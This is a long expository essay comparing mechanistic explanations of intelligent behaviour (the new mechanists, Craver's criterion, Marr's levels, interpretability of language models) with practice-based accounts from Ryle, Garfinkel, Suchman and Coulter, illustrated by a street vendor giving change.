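# Explaining intelligent behaviour by internal mechanisms or by practice in context

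## The question and the kinds of explanation on offer

There are two main kinds of explanation for intelligent behaviour in people or machines. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists mostly look for an internal mechanism. They take the system apart, physically or in theory, and show how its parts produce its behaviour. A smaller number of sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers study the activity where it happens and describe how the participants keep it orderly. The two camps have argued since the mid-twentieth century about where the intelligence of the behaviour lies. AI systems have revived the argument, because researchers can read every number inside them and still find their behaviour hard to explain.

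A street vendor sells a mango for 3.40. The customer hands over a ten, and the vendor gives back 6.60. What explains why the vendor gave the right change?

One answer describes what happens in the vendor's head. The vendor recognises the note, holds the price in memory, works out the difference, picks coins to match and moves a hand. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, generalise this answer by describing a person as a "physical symbol system", which has a memory for symbols (patterns that stand for something), processes that turn sensory input into symbols, and processes that turn symbols into movement. Experiments can then test which symbols the vendor uses and in what order. A vendor who subtracts 3.40 from 10 should be slow on different prices from a vendor who adds up from 3.40, so a psychologist might tell them apart by timing them.

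The other answer concerns the stall. The vendor leaves the ten on the cash box, in plain sight, and counts coins into the customer's palm while saying "three-fifty, four, five, ten". The customer counts along. Nobody has subtracted anything, and neither of them may have thought of the figure 6.60. If a coin is missing, both can see that the count is wrong, and either can stop it. On this answer, the correct change comes from a way of selling that vendor and customer both learned long before, and researchers should study how they carry it out together. This stall is invented, but psychologists have studied arithmetic at real ones.

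Much of the dispute is over the explanandum, the thing to be explained. It might be the sum the vendor handed over this morning, the vendor's ability to make change for any price, or the fact that the handover counts as giving change. The sociologist Jeff Coulter cares most about this last kind of fact. In *Twenty-five Theses against Cognitivism* (2008), he points out that the same flexing of a finger can be beckoning, loosening up before playing the piano or, with a gun in the hand, murder. He grants that neurobiology explains the movement completely, but argues that it cannot explain which action the movement was, because that depends on the circumstances and the rules that bear on them. Coins passing from hand to hand could likewise be change, alms or a bribe. The finger example is convincing about what makes a movement a murder, but it leaves open whether something in the killer's brain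 helps to explain why he did it.

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a clock with a heap of sand. Swapping two grains doesn't change the heap's weight, but a clock works only if its parts are in the right places and move at the right times. A practice is a recognisable way of doing something that people learn, carry out and correct together in particular settings. Giving change and queueing are both practices.

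Cognitivism is the view that inner processes operating on representations explain intelligent behaviour. A representation is something inside a system that stands for something else, as the vendor's memory of the price stands for the price. Critics sometimes use "cognitivism" much more broadly. *Was Blumer a cognitivist?* notes that in its broadest sense the term covers any account in which people's beliefs, attitudes or interpretations help to explain what they do. In that sense, it is cognitivist to say that the vendor gave back 6.60 because she thought the mango cost 3.40. An argument against computation in the brain may not affect that explanation, so it matters which sense a critic has in mind.

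### Behaviour, test performance and practice

An observer can study behaviour, test performance or practice without opening anybody's head, which is probably why people confuse them.

Behaviour in the behaviourists' sense is a response to a stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* separates three doctrines that share the name. Methodological behaviourists hold that psychology should study behaviour, not mental states. Psychological behaviourists add that the causes of behaviour all lie in the environment. If a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, and food follows, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever the next time the light comes on. The light is the stimulus, the press is the response and the food is the reinforcement. Analytical behaviourists hold that to ascribe a belief to someone is to describe how that person tends to act. A psychological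 behaviourist would treat the vendor much like the rat. The note and the price are stimuli, the coins are the response, and the reactions of contented and angry customers over the years are the reinforcement. B. F. Skinner, the most influential of the school, did not deny that inner states exist, but he thought that citing them only postponed the explanation, since thinking is itself behaviour that needs explaining.

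Test performance is narrower. It is a score on questions the tester has chosen, marked by a scheme the tester has also chosen. A tester could give the vendor fifty written subtractions, or send fifty researchers to the stall posing as customers. Using either score commits no one to a doctrine about causes, and cognitivists often use scores and response times as evidence about mechanisms. Historically, though, defining intelligence by test scores went along with behaviourism. The psychologist George Miller trained at Harvard in the 1940s, when behaviourism was dominant there. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recalls that under behaviourism's influence "intelligence became what intelligence tests test".

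In 1950 Alan Turing made the best-known attempt to judge intelligence by performance alone. He argued that if a questioner cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, the machine deserves to be called intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. In *Representing practice in cognitive science*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1988) discusses this argument alongside ELIZA, a family of programs from the 1960s. She writes that the programs searched the user's typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence by a rule attached to that word. If they found no keyword, they printed an empty remark or, sometimes, an earlier rearrangement. Some people who thought they were typing to a colleague never noticed that it was a program. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the programs, denied that they were intelligent because their procedure was crude, which is an appeal to mechanism.

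Suchman raised a different objection, that ELIZA's users supplied the meaning of its replies themselves. Students did the same in an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, when they found coherent advice in a counsellor's random yes-or-no answers. In conversation between people, both sides supply meaning, and both watch for signs that they have misunderstood each other. ELIZA could not notice a misunderstanding, so its success in fooling people was no evidence that it was taking part in a conversation.

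The distinguishing feature of a practice is that people take part in it. A vendor who scores perfectly in written subtraction is still bad at giving change if they count the coins inside a closed fist, because the customer cannot check the count. Another vendor might fail the written test but never short-change anyone.

Garfinkel made practices in this sense the subject of a programme, ethnomethodology, which describes the methods people use to make their activities orderly and recognisable to one another. Sharrock, in *What is Ethnomethodology?*, describes these methods as methodical ways of organising practical affairs so that they are "observable and reportable". This emphasis on the observable can make ethnomethodology sound like behaviourism, and both prefer public evidence to guesses about hidden processes.

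But behaviourism and ethnomethodology study different things. According to Clayman (2001), ethnomethodology studies practical reasoning, or how people make sense of their situation and decide what to do in it. Behaviourists wanted to remove talk of reasoning from psychology or translate it into other terms. Ethnomethodologists think they can study reasoning because so much of it takes place in public. The vendor counts aloud so that the customer can follow the count, and an onlooker can hear it too. The two schools also treat rules differently. As Clayman presents Garfinkel's view, people decide for themselves what a norm means in a given case and whether it applies, whereas a conditioned response leaves no room for such judgment. The behaviourist John Watson wanted to predict and control behaviour, while ethnomethodologists describe how people act without explaining it by their learning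 history.

Suchman's term "situated action" refers to action that depends in essential ways on its material and social circumstances. Some researchers who took up the term built programs that were supposed to respond directly to their surroundings without detailed inner models. Vera and Simon saw in this "a striking resemblance to classical S-R behaviorism" (S-R for stimulus and response). The comparison has some force against those programs but much less against Garfinkel, who describes people as interpreting what they see and answering to one another for what they do. Coulter, who works in Garfinkel's tradition, rejects both behaviourism and cognitivism. He objects that both use "stimulus" sometimes for energy striking a sense organ and sometimes for a situation as a person understands it. When a vendor is handed a ten-unit note, for example, the word could refer to the light reaching the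 vendor's eye or to the note as something the vendor has to recognise as money.

### How the dispute developed

Around 1900, psychologists studied the mind by introspection, reporting on their own experience. Other people could not check these reports, and the behaviourists wanted a science that allowed this. Watson published his programme in 1913, and some form of behaviourism dominated experimental psychology in the United States from roughly the 1920s to the 1950s.

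Miller dates the birth of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that did logic. A team from IBM had used a computer with 2,048 words of memory to test a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. Noam Chomsky spoke on grammar and Miller on the limits of short-term memory. Three years later Chomsky published a hostile review of Skinner's book on language. He pointed out that by the age of four or five, children understand and produce sentences that they have never heard and that nobody has individually reinforced. Meanwhile, the computer made inner processes a respectable subject of study again. As Suchman reconstructs the reasoning, a program that models a mental process and produces the right outward behaviour has passed at least a test of sufficiency. This shows that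 a process of this kind could produce the behaviour, but not whether people use it.

Opposition came first from philosophers. Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein argued at mid-century against picturing intelligence as a hidden inner process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places them among the analytical behaviourists, with some hesitation about Wittgenstein, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they mostly thought the behaviourists' scientific hopes were futile. Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* followed in 1967. His teacher Talcott Parsons had explained social order by the values people absorb as they grow up. Garfinkel thought this explanation was incomplete, because people must be able to tell what is going on before any value can guide them. Clayman calls this the "cognitive problem of order", though the term is unrelated to cognitivism.

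In the 1980s the criticism reached computing. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, challenged the assumption in cognitive science that plans come before actions and prescribe them. She held that people use plans to prepare for action and to talk about it afterwards. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores criticised the design of computer systems in a similar way in 1986, and the anthropologist Jean Lave did the same for theories of learning in 1988. Vera and Simon answered that these criticisms did not threaten symbolic theory. They wrote that thirty-five years of working programs had simulated human thinking in many areas, and that even the programs the critics admired contained representations. Neither side could inspect the processes they were arguing about, and Vera and Simon conceded that nobody knew how the brain represents symbols.

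With artificial neural networks that obstacle is gone, at least for machines.

### What a language model is, and what it means to look inside one

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in it receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. The function f may simply replace negative totals with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation, which passes to units further along. The weights and b's are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

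A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each turned into a list of numbers. Layer after layer of units transforms these lists, and in most current models an operation called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for earlier tokens. At the end the network produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

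pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "The mango costs 3.40 and she paid with a ten, so her change is", and only three next tokens are possible, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again for each further token in the answer.

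A language model gets its weights through training. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable, and this happens trillions of times. Companies then usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good replies. Nobody writes in a procedure for making change. If the finished model can do it, the procedure is somewhere in the weights, and its makers have to look for it like anyone else.

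Looking inside a model starts with reading those numbers. Researchers can list every parameter and record every activation while the model processes a prompt. They can also alter both. Changing a parameter affects every later run, while changing an activation affects only the current one. Researchers can even record some activations during one prompt and insert them while the model processes another, to see whether the output shifts accordingly. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use such data, with tools such as probes and circuits, to explain the model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

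Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can calculate exactly how probable the model makes each next token, but that calculation is just running the model. Explaining the model's answer requires a shorter account from which a person could have predicted it.

### What would make one explanation better than another

An explanation of the vendor's skill should yield predictions, such as which prices lead to mistakes, but successful prediction is not enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives two standard examples of prediction without explanation. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not explain it. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but neither explains why the pole is that tall.

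Intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes, exposes such cases quickly, because pushing the barometer's needle down brings no rain. It can also test both accounts of the vendor. If the vendor subtracts mentally, having to remember a telephone number at the same time should cause errors. If the vendor relies instead on counting aloud with the note in view, hiding the note or silencing the count should cause more errors. However, a change that makes no difference does not prove that the part was idle. Quanta Magazine reports that neural networks can contain several independent groups of components doing the same job, and that when researchers switch one part off, other parts sometimes take over its work.

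Understanding is harder to measure. A person who understands how something works can answer questions about untried cases and explain the answers. The ideal gas law describes how gases expand when heated without explaining why. With a full print-out of a language model's weights, a person could calculate the model's output exactly and intervene on the model in any way, but could also read the print-out for a lifetime without learning how the model works out the change due on a purchase.

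The practice-based critics also require an explanation to fit what the participants recognise themselves as doing. Coulter borrows an example from Michael Polanyi. A cyclist stays upright by adjusting the curvature of the path in proportion to the imbalance divided by the square of the speed. Competent cyclists ride in accordance with this formula, though most have never heard of it. Coulter concludes that they are not following it, since nobody can follow a rule they know nothing about, but he allows that an engineer could build a good simulation on it. Vera and Simon reply that awareness is a poor guide to internal processes. People recognise an object without being able to list the features that identify it, even though some process picked those features out.

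The reply works well when what needs explaining is how a person keeps a bicycle upright, and the cyclist's own view has no special authority there. But it does not help to establish what the person is doing. Before anyone can search a brain or a network for the mechanism that gives correct change, someone who knows how buying and selling work has to say which outputs count as correct change.

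## How a mechanistic explanation is built and tested

Deciding which outputs count as correct change is the first step towards finding the mechanism that produces them. The fullest accounts of the later steps come from the new mechanists, philosophers who have studied since the 1990s how biologists explain. They were reacting against a view, modelled on physics, that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature. Bechtel and Abrahamsen reply in *Explanation* that a biologist who has a law usually still wants an explanation. For instance, in the last phase of respiration, cells consume oxygen and produce ATP, a molecule that stores energy, in a ratio of one to three. Anyone can use this ratio to predict a cell's output without knowing why it holds. The ratio holds because the process that makes ATP occurs three times in a chain of reactions that ends with water.

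Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, call the parts of a mechanism entities, such as a molecule or a valve, and what the parts do activities, such as binding or opening. They require a mechanism to produce regular changes "from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that this wording suggests a linear sequence, when many biological mechanisms run continuously and respond to larger mechanisms around them. Neither group claims that every explanation in science describes a mechanism.

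### From the phenomenon to the parts

Together, the two accounts amount to a procedure in which researchers specify the phenomenon, split the system into parts and activities, find out where each activity happens, work out how everything fits together, and test the resulting explanation by interfering with the system. They usually go back and forth between these steps for years. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) recommends much the same steps for artificial neural networks.

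Specifying the phenomenon includes saying when it occurs. Yeast ferments sugar only when oxygen is absent, so a researcher who asked only what yeast does with sugar could end up looking for two mechanisms at once.

Researchers can split the system in two ways. A biochemist might start from the overall result, such as the breakdown of glucose, and work out which smaller chemical changes would add up to it, while a microscopist might start from the structures visible in the cell. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that different fields often take these two approaches, and that the results may not match at first. For example, microscopists found the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion several years before anyone knew what it was for.

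The next step is to match activities to parts, and a good match is evidence that both are real. For decades many biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure they could see in stained cells, was only an effect of the stain. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued for this and produced similar shapes from materials much like those in the stain. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packs them for release. After that, no serious researcher doubted that the structure existed.

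Besides listing the parts and what each does, a mechanistic explanation has to describe how they are organised. For example, one product of glucose breakdown feeds a second set of reactions. When the cell makes more of it than those reactions can use, the surplus inhibits an enzyme earlier in the breakdown, and production slows. Someone who knew what every part did but had missed this feedback loop would expect the surplus to keep growing.

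Machamer and colleagues use the sodium channel, a protein in the wall of a nerve cell, as an example of a finished description. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside, and there is more sodium outside. A rise in voltage near the channel repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped section of the protein, which turns and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped loops then move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions, which are positive, flow in until the inside is briefly about 50 millivolts positive. Each step makes the next one understandable. If nobody can yet say how one step leads to the next, they call the description a sketch. They also observe that each field stops at parts it accepts without further explanation. Molecular biologists, for example, explain things in terms of molecules that push, bond and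 diffuse, and rarely go on to quantum physics.

The standard way to test a proposed mechanism is to intervene on one part while the mechanism runs, but other evidence can also rule out a proposal. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins from amino acids. It showed the source of energy and the place in the cell, but no step that put the amino acids in the right order. The following year James Watson sketched a mechanism that included such a step. He supposed that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, had holes of different shapes along its length, and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it.

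Watson's idea was clear and fitted what biologists then knew, but it was wrong. Most RNA turned out to be very similar even in species whose DNA differed greatly, so its holes could hardly produce such different proteins. Biologists eventually found that a separate molecule, messenger RNA, carries the order, and that weak chemical bonds do the sorting Watson had attributed to the shapes of the holes. Machamer and colleagues conclude that a false mechanism can make a phenomenon as intelligible as a true one. Feeling that one understands a phenomenon is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is true. Still, biologists could learn from the failure which part of the mechanism to replace. Bechtel and Abrahamsen consider this typical of mechanisms and much less typical of laws, since researchers usually test a mechanism one component at a time.

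### Craver's criterion for what belongs to a mechanism

Many things inside a system have nothing to do with a given behaviour. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a criterion, mutual manipulability, for telling which parts belong to the mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, sets out its two conditions. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for some behaviour if:

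- (A) an intervention that changes the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and
- (B) an intervention that changes the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

Suppose the mango vendor buys a machine that gives change. It reads the customer's note, subtracts the price, stores the answer in a register and pays out that amount. A lamp on the casing glows in proportion to the number in the register, and a 12-volt supply powers everything. When a customer feeds in a ten for a mango that costs 3.40, the register holds 6.60, the lamp glows at 66 units and the machine pays out 6.60. The vendor's engineer intervenes on each part in two ways.

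| Part | Condition A: change the part while the machine handles a ten | Condition B: feed in a twenty instead of a ten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Force the number down to 5.60, and the payout falls to 5.60 | The number rises from 6.60 to 16.60 | Component |
| Lamp | Unscrew it, and the payout stays at 6.60 | The brightness rises from 66 to 166 | Fails A |
| Power supply | Cut it from 12 volts to 0, and the payout falls to 0 | The voltage stays at 12 | Fails B |

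The criterion distinguishes a component of the mechanism from a side effect (the lamp) and a background condition (the power supply). However, small details can change the result. In a real machine, the voltage might dip slightly while the motor pushed out the extra coins, and the power supply would then satisfy condition B as well. Neither condition requires the parts to be inside one person's body.

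Most of the criticism concerns condition B. Craver took his idea of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, which requires anyone testing whether one thing causes another to change the first without affecting the second by some other route. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this requirement rules out Craver's use of interventions. The register's holding 16.60 is part of the machine's handling of a twenty. Nobody can change the whole first and have that change then affect the register, because changing the register is part of changing the whole. Either nothing ever satisfies condition B, and the machine has no components, or the whole causes changes in its own parts, which Craver denies. Baumgartner and Gebharter also tried loosening Woodward's theory to avoid both results, but concluded that experiments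 could then provide no evidence that anything is a component.

Craver's reading of condition B removes some of the difficulty. As Franklin-Hall reports it, intervening on the whole means setting its inputs so that it produces the behaviour in question. Feeding in a twenty is then an ordinary cause that changes the register, which in turn changes the payout. Together, the two conditions show that the register lies on the causal path from the note to the coins, without requiring the whole to act on its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich add that the critics conflate what it means to call something a component with what makes it one and how experimenters find out.

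Craver had claimed that experiments linking a whole to its parts identify components, that these experiments are interventions, and that a mechanism and its components do not cause changes in each other. Prychitko (2019) found no existing account that respected all three claims, and proposed her own in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*. For the change machine, at least, reading condition B as a claim about inputs seems good enough, because an engineer can feed in a twenty and watch the register without settling how wholes relate to parts.

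### Marr's three levels

The engineer now knows that the register matters, but the machine can be understood in more than one way. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, summarise three levels of analysis that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio outlined in 1982. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the series of steps and the representations it uses to solve that problem. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the steps.

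For giving change, the computational level is the amount paid minus the price. The algorithm might be subtraction, or it might be counting up from the price, as the vendor did at the stall. The hardware might be transistors, gears or neurons.

A mechanism fills in the implementation level, and also the algorithmic level if each step of the algorithm corresponds to something a part does. A program can give the right answers without meeting this condition. For example, Machamer and colleagues mention programs that work out a protein's amino acids from a DNA sequence. Such a program represents the scheme that cells follow, but the computer running it is a very different kind of mechanism.

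The computational level mostly describes the phenomenon, so it comes before the search for a mechanism. It can also support explanations of its own. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, describes Mazviita Chirimuuta's argument that some models in neuroscience explain a neural circuit by showing that it codes information in the most efficient way for its task. Such a model doesn't break the circuit into parts, and many different mechanisms could carry out the same computation. David Kaplan and Craver reply that these models are abstract descriptions of mechanisms, with less explanatory power because they leave so much out. Chirimuuta seems right that explaining why a circuit is efficient is separate from explaining how it works. Its efficiency may help explain why it is arranged as it is.

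### Why defenders insist on looking inside

The formula "amount paid minus price" predicts everything the machine pays out, but it would predict just as well for a machine that counted up from the price, or for one that looked up each answer in a stored table. The formula alone is not enough to predict how the three machines would differ in their faults or speed. Damage to one entry in the table would spoil the change for only one combination of note and price, while a fault in the subtracting machine would probably spoil many. The counting machine might take longer over larger amounts.

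Defenders of mechanistic explanation therefore hold that a model of inputs and outputs, however accurate, only redescribes what it was supposed to explain. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) compare offering such a model to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to bring on sleep. They argue that a model explains how a system works only if it reveals at least something about the parts and activities that produce the behaviour, though it need not include every detail.

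Siegel and Craver do not apply this requirement to every question. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, the ideal gas law cannot explain why gases expand on heating, but it helps to explain the pop, because it relates temperature to volume and Anna changed the temperature. They thus accept that a law without a mechanism can identify a real cause, as long as the cause is an earlier event such as the heating. Their case for looking inside a system is strong when the question is how the system does something, but it does not make mechanisms the only explanations worth having.

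### Which parts, and how much detail

Franklin-Hall agrees that explanations often show how things work, but argues that the new mechanists have not said which descriptions of those workings are good. Her example is a neuron that releases chemical signals at one end when such signals reach it at the other. The textbook explanation follows the signal through receptors, channels and ions. She constructs three rivals, all with organised parts that change in regular ways. One includes a slight vibration of the cell membrane that always accompanies the incoming signal but has no effect on what follows. Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each changing the state of the next, and the last describes every atom.

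Craver's criterion excludes the vibration, like the lamp on the change machine, because the neuron would still release its signal if someone stopped the vibration. The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. They satisfy both conditions, since altering one of them can stop the release and exposing the neuron to a signal changes all four.

Craver suggests other marks of a genuine part, such as being detectable with several kinds of instrument and having stable properties. Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons can meet these criteria too. Machamer and colleagues come close to saying that the right parts are the ones scientists in a field accept. Franklin-Hall objects that this describes what scientists do without explaining why it is a good way to divide up a neuron.

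Describing a system in terms of atoms raises the question of how much detail an explanation should include. Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold that scientists explain a system by its immediate parts, then explain those parts separately by theirs, and so on. Franklin-Hall replies that nobody can identify the immediate parts without first knowing which parts are genuine. She also asks why, if going down one level improves an explanation, going down ten would not improve it more.

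None of this makes the textbook account of the neuron wrong. The quarter-neuron account isn't false either, but people can use it to answer very few questions. A pharmacologist, for example, could not use it to predict the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels. If this kind of usefulness determines which parts are the right ones, though, then the right parts depend on which changes people want to predict or bring about, and the mechanists' procedure does not specify those changes.

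### A trial on a microprocessor

Biologists rarely have a known correct answer to check their results against, so Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a processor that engineers already understand. The processor, the MOS 6502, was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and applied the methods to the simulated chip.

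Any computer science student can learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. It keeps numbers in registers and does sums in an arithmetic unit, which contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this the methods would recover.

First, the researchers damaged the chip, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games when damaged, and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. It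 would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

The other methods found patterns too:

- **Tuning.** Neuroscientists often ask what makes a neuron fire. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording display had any direct role in setting it.
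- **Granger causality.** This statistical method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of sums. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- **Dimensionality reduction.** This method summarises the activity of thousands of units as a few underlying signals. It picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.
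- **Wiring analysis.** An algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections. Physically, the chip has only one type.

Some of these findings are true, and the clock is a real part of the machine. But none of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or how gates make up adders and adders make up an arithmetic unit.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip differs from a brain. Brains work more slowly, do far more at once, and evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. The simulation also covered only the games starting up, with nobody playing them. Yet several differences made the researchers' task easier. The chip does nothing at random, and they could record and alter every transistor. Brains also compensate for disturbances. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011)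 discusses evidence that this compensation defeats Granger causality analysis, one of the methods that had some success on the chip.

The results suggest that interventions and plentiful data may not be enough to reveal a mechanism. A so-called Donkey Kong transistor would probably meet both of Craver's conditions for counting as a component, since forcing it on stops the game, and running a different game changes when it switches. Yet establishing this would not explain what the transistor does.

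Much of the trouble came from the choice of phenomenon. Starting up Donkey Kong uses many of the chip's abilities, so damage almost anywhere can prevent it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the same experiment would have shown more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also think a better theory would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

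## The argument that intelligence is not an inner process

Ryle and Wittgenstein thought that anyone who looks inside a person for the process that makes an action intelligent, as one might look for the adder in a processor, has misunderstood what intelligence is. Sociologists in Harold Garfinkel's tradition later used Ryle's and Wittgenstein's arguments against cognitive science.

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes the university is another building, when it is the way the ones he has seen are organised. Ryle calls this a category mistake, and he thought philosophers since Descartes had made one about minds. They supposed that when people calculate, argue or joke, a hidden performance lies behind the visible one. Ryle denied that doing something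 intelligently means doing two things, one in the mind and one with the body, though he accepted that mental processes such as long division occur.

A mechanist could accept the Oxford example, since a mechanism's organisation isn't an extra part of it either. Ryle makes a more ambitious claim in his main argument.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle's target is the view that a person acts intelligently by first thinking of the right rule or principle and then carrying it out. A chef would have to recite the recipe silently before cooking, and a chess player would have to run through the rules before each move. Ryle calls this "the intellectualist legend". His argument against it goes like this:

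1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person has first thought intelligently about what to do.
2. Thinking about what to do is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So the person must already have thought intelligently about how to think about what to do, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of thoughts before acting.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

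Choosing and applying a principle raises the same problem. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man has to think of a relevant moral principle rather than a recipe, and it takes some intelligence to know what is relevant. He must then fit the principle to his situation. Ryle remarks that a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by accepting Clausewitz's principles of strategy. He adds that witty people cannot say what rules their jokes follow, and that people reasoned well before Aristotle wrote down any rules for it.

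To explain what makes an action intelligent, Ryle compares a clown who trips on purpose with a clumsy man who trips by accident. The two falls may look the same, but the clown has rehearsed his, saves it for when the children can see, and takes care not to get hurt. Ryle concludes that the clown's skill is a disposition, a standing readiness to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and not a second event behind the fall. He reserves the word "intelligent" for those who watch for their own mistakes and try to do better, which excludes a clock that keeps good time and a trained seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. A machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block is an awkward case for this account, because it would look up every reply in a stored table and so would seem to have all the right dispositions.

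The regress refutes the legend, but only because the earlier thinking has to be intelligent too. If what happens before the vendor speaks is a process that nobody performs well or badly, such as a change in some nerve cells, the regress stops after one step. Calling a skill a disposition does not rule out a mechanism either. Glass is disposed to shatter, and a physicist can explain why by describing how its atoms bond.

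Ryle named few opponents, and some readers have wondered whether anyone ever believed the legend. Dennett defends him in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. He thinks Ryle was after mistakes that few people avoid, even though everybody scoffs at them when someone points them out. At least one of Ryle's opponents, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, recognised himself in the description. Fodor saw that Ryle's objections applied to most of cognitive psychology, and admitted that if they were sound he was "in trouble", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quotes him. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that the recent debate over whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true has largely misread Ryle.

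### Fodor's replies

Fodor began by separating two claims that Ryle had attacked together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he distinguished the claim that inner mental states cause behaviour from the claim that they belong to a non-physical substance. A psychologist can accept the first claim and reject the second.

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, pictures a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following instructions. The person need not be able to state these instructions. The obvious objection is that the little man's own skill now needs explaining. Fodor answers that the instructions explain the skill, and that the little man only stands in for faculties that psychologists cannot yet describe. Stich and Nichols suggest that this was perhaps the earliest philosophical account of how psychologists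 explain an ability by knowledge the person is unaware of having.

Fodor himself uses the regress. He argues that if speaking Latin well needed different instructions from speaking Latin, then doing that well would need still others, and so on. He concludes that someone who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as an ordinary Latin speaker, only better, which is close to Ryle's view of the clown.

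Fodor gave a fuller answer in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he proposed that people think by computing with symbols in an innate inner language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* summarises the theory as the view that the brain is a computer and thinking is a computational process. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, describes how Fodor tries to stop the regress. A computer has to translate a program into machine code before running it, but it can run the machine code without further translation because engineers have built it so that each instruction physically causes the right step.

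Dennett welcomed this model in a review of the book. He wrote that a computer's command to dig "goes straight to the shovel", through a lot of switching machinery but without anyone having to understand and obey it. A designer can divide a clever task among less clever parts, then divide those tasks again, until each is simple enough for a switch. The change machine subtracts in this way, without considering how to subtract.

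Tanney accepts that this could make the regress harmless, but she sees no reason in it to think that people work like computers. In Fodor's model of deliberation, a person lists the available actions, predicts their consequences, ranks them and chooses. Fodor conceded that an angel might act rationally without doing any of this, but held that human beings probably need something like it. Tanney replies that since the concept of rational action does not require such operations, it makes no sense to look for mechanisms that perform them. This doesn't follow. The concept of a protein doesn't require messenger RNA either, yet biologists found messenger RNA by asking what puts amino acids in the right order.

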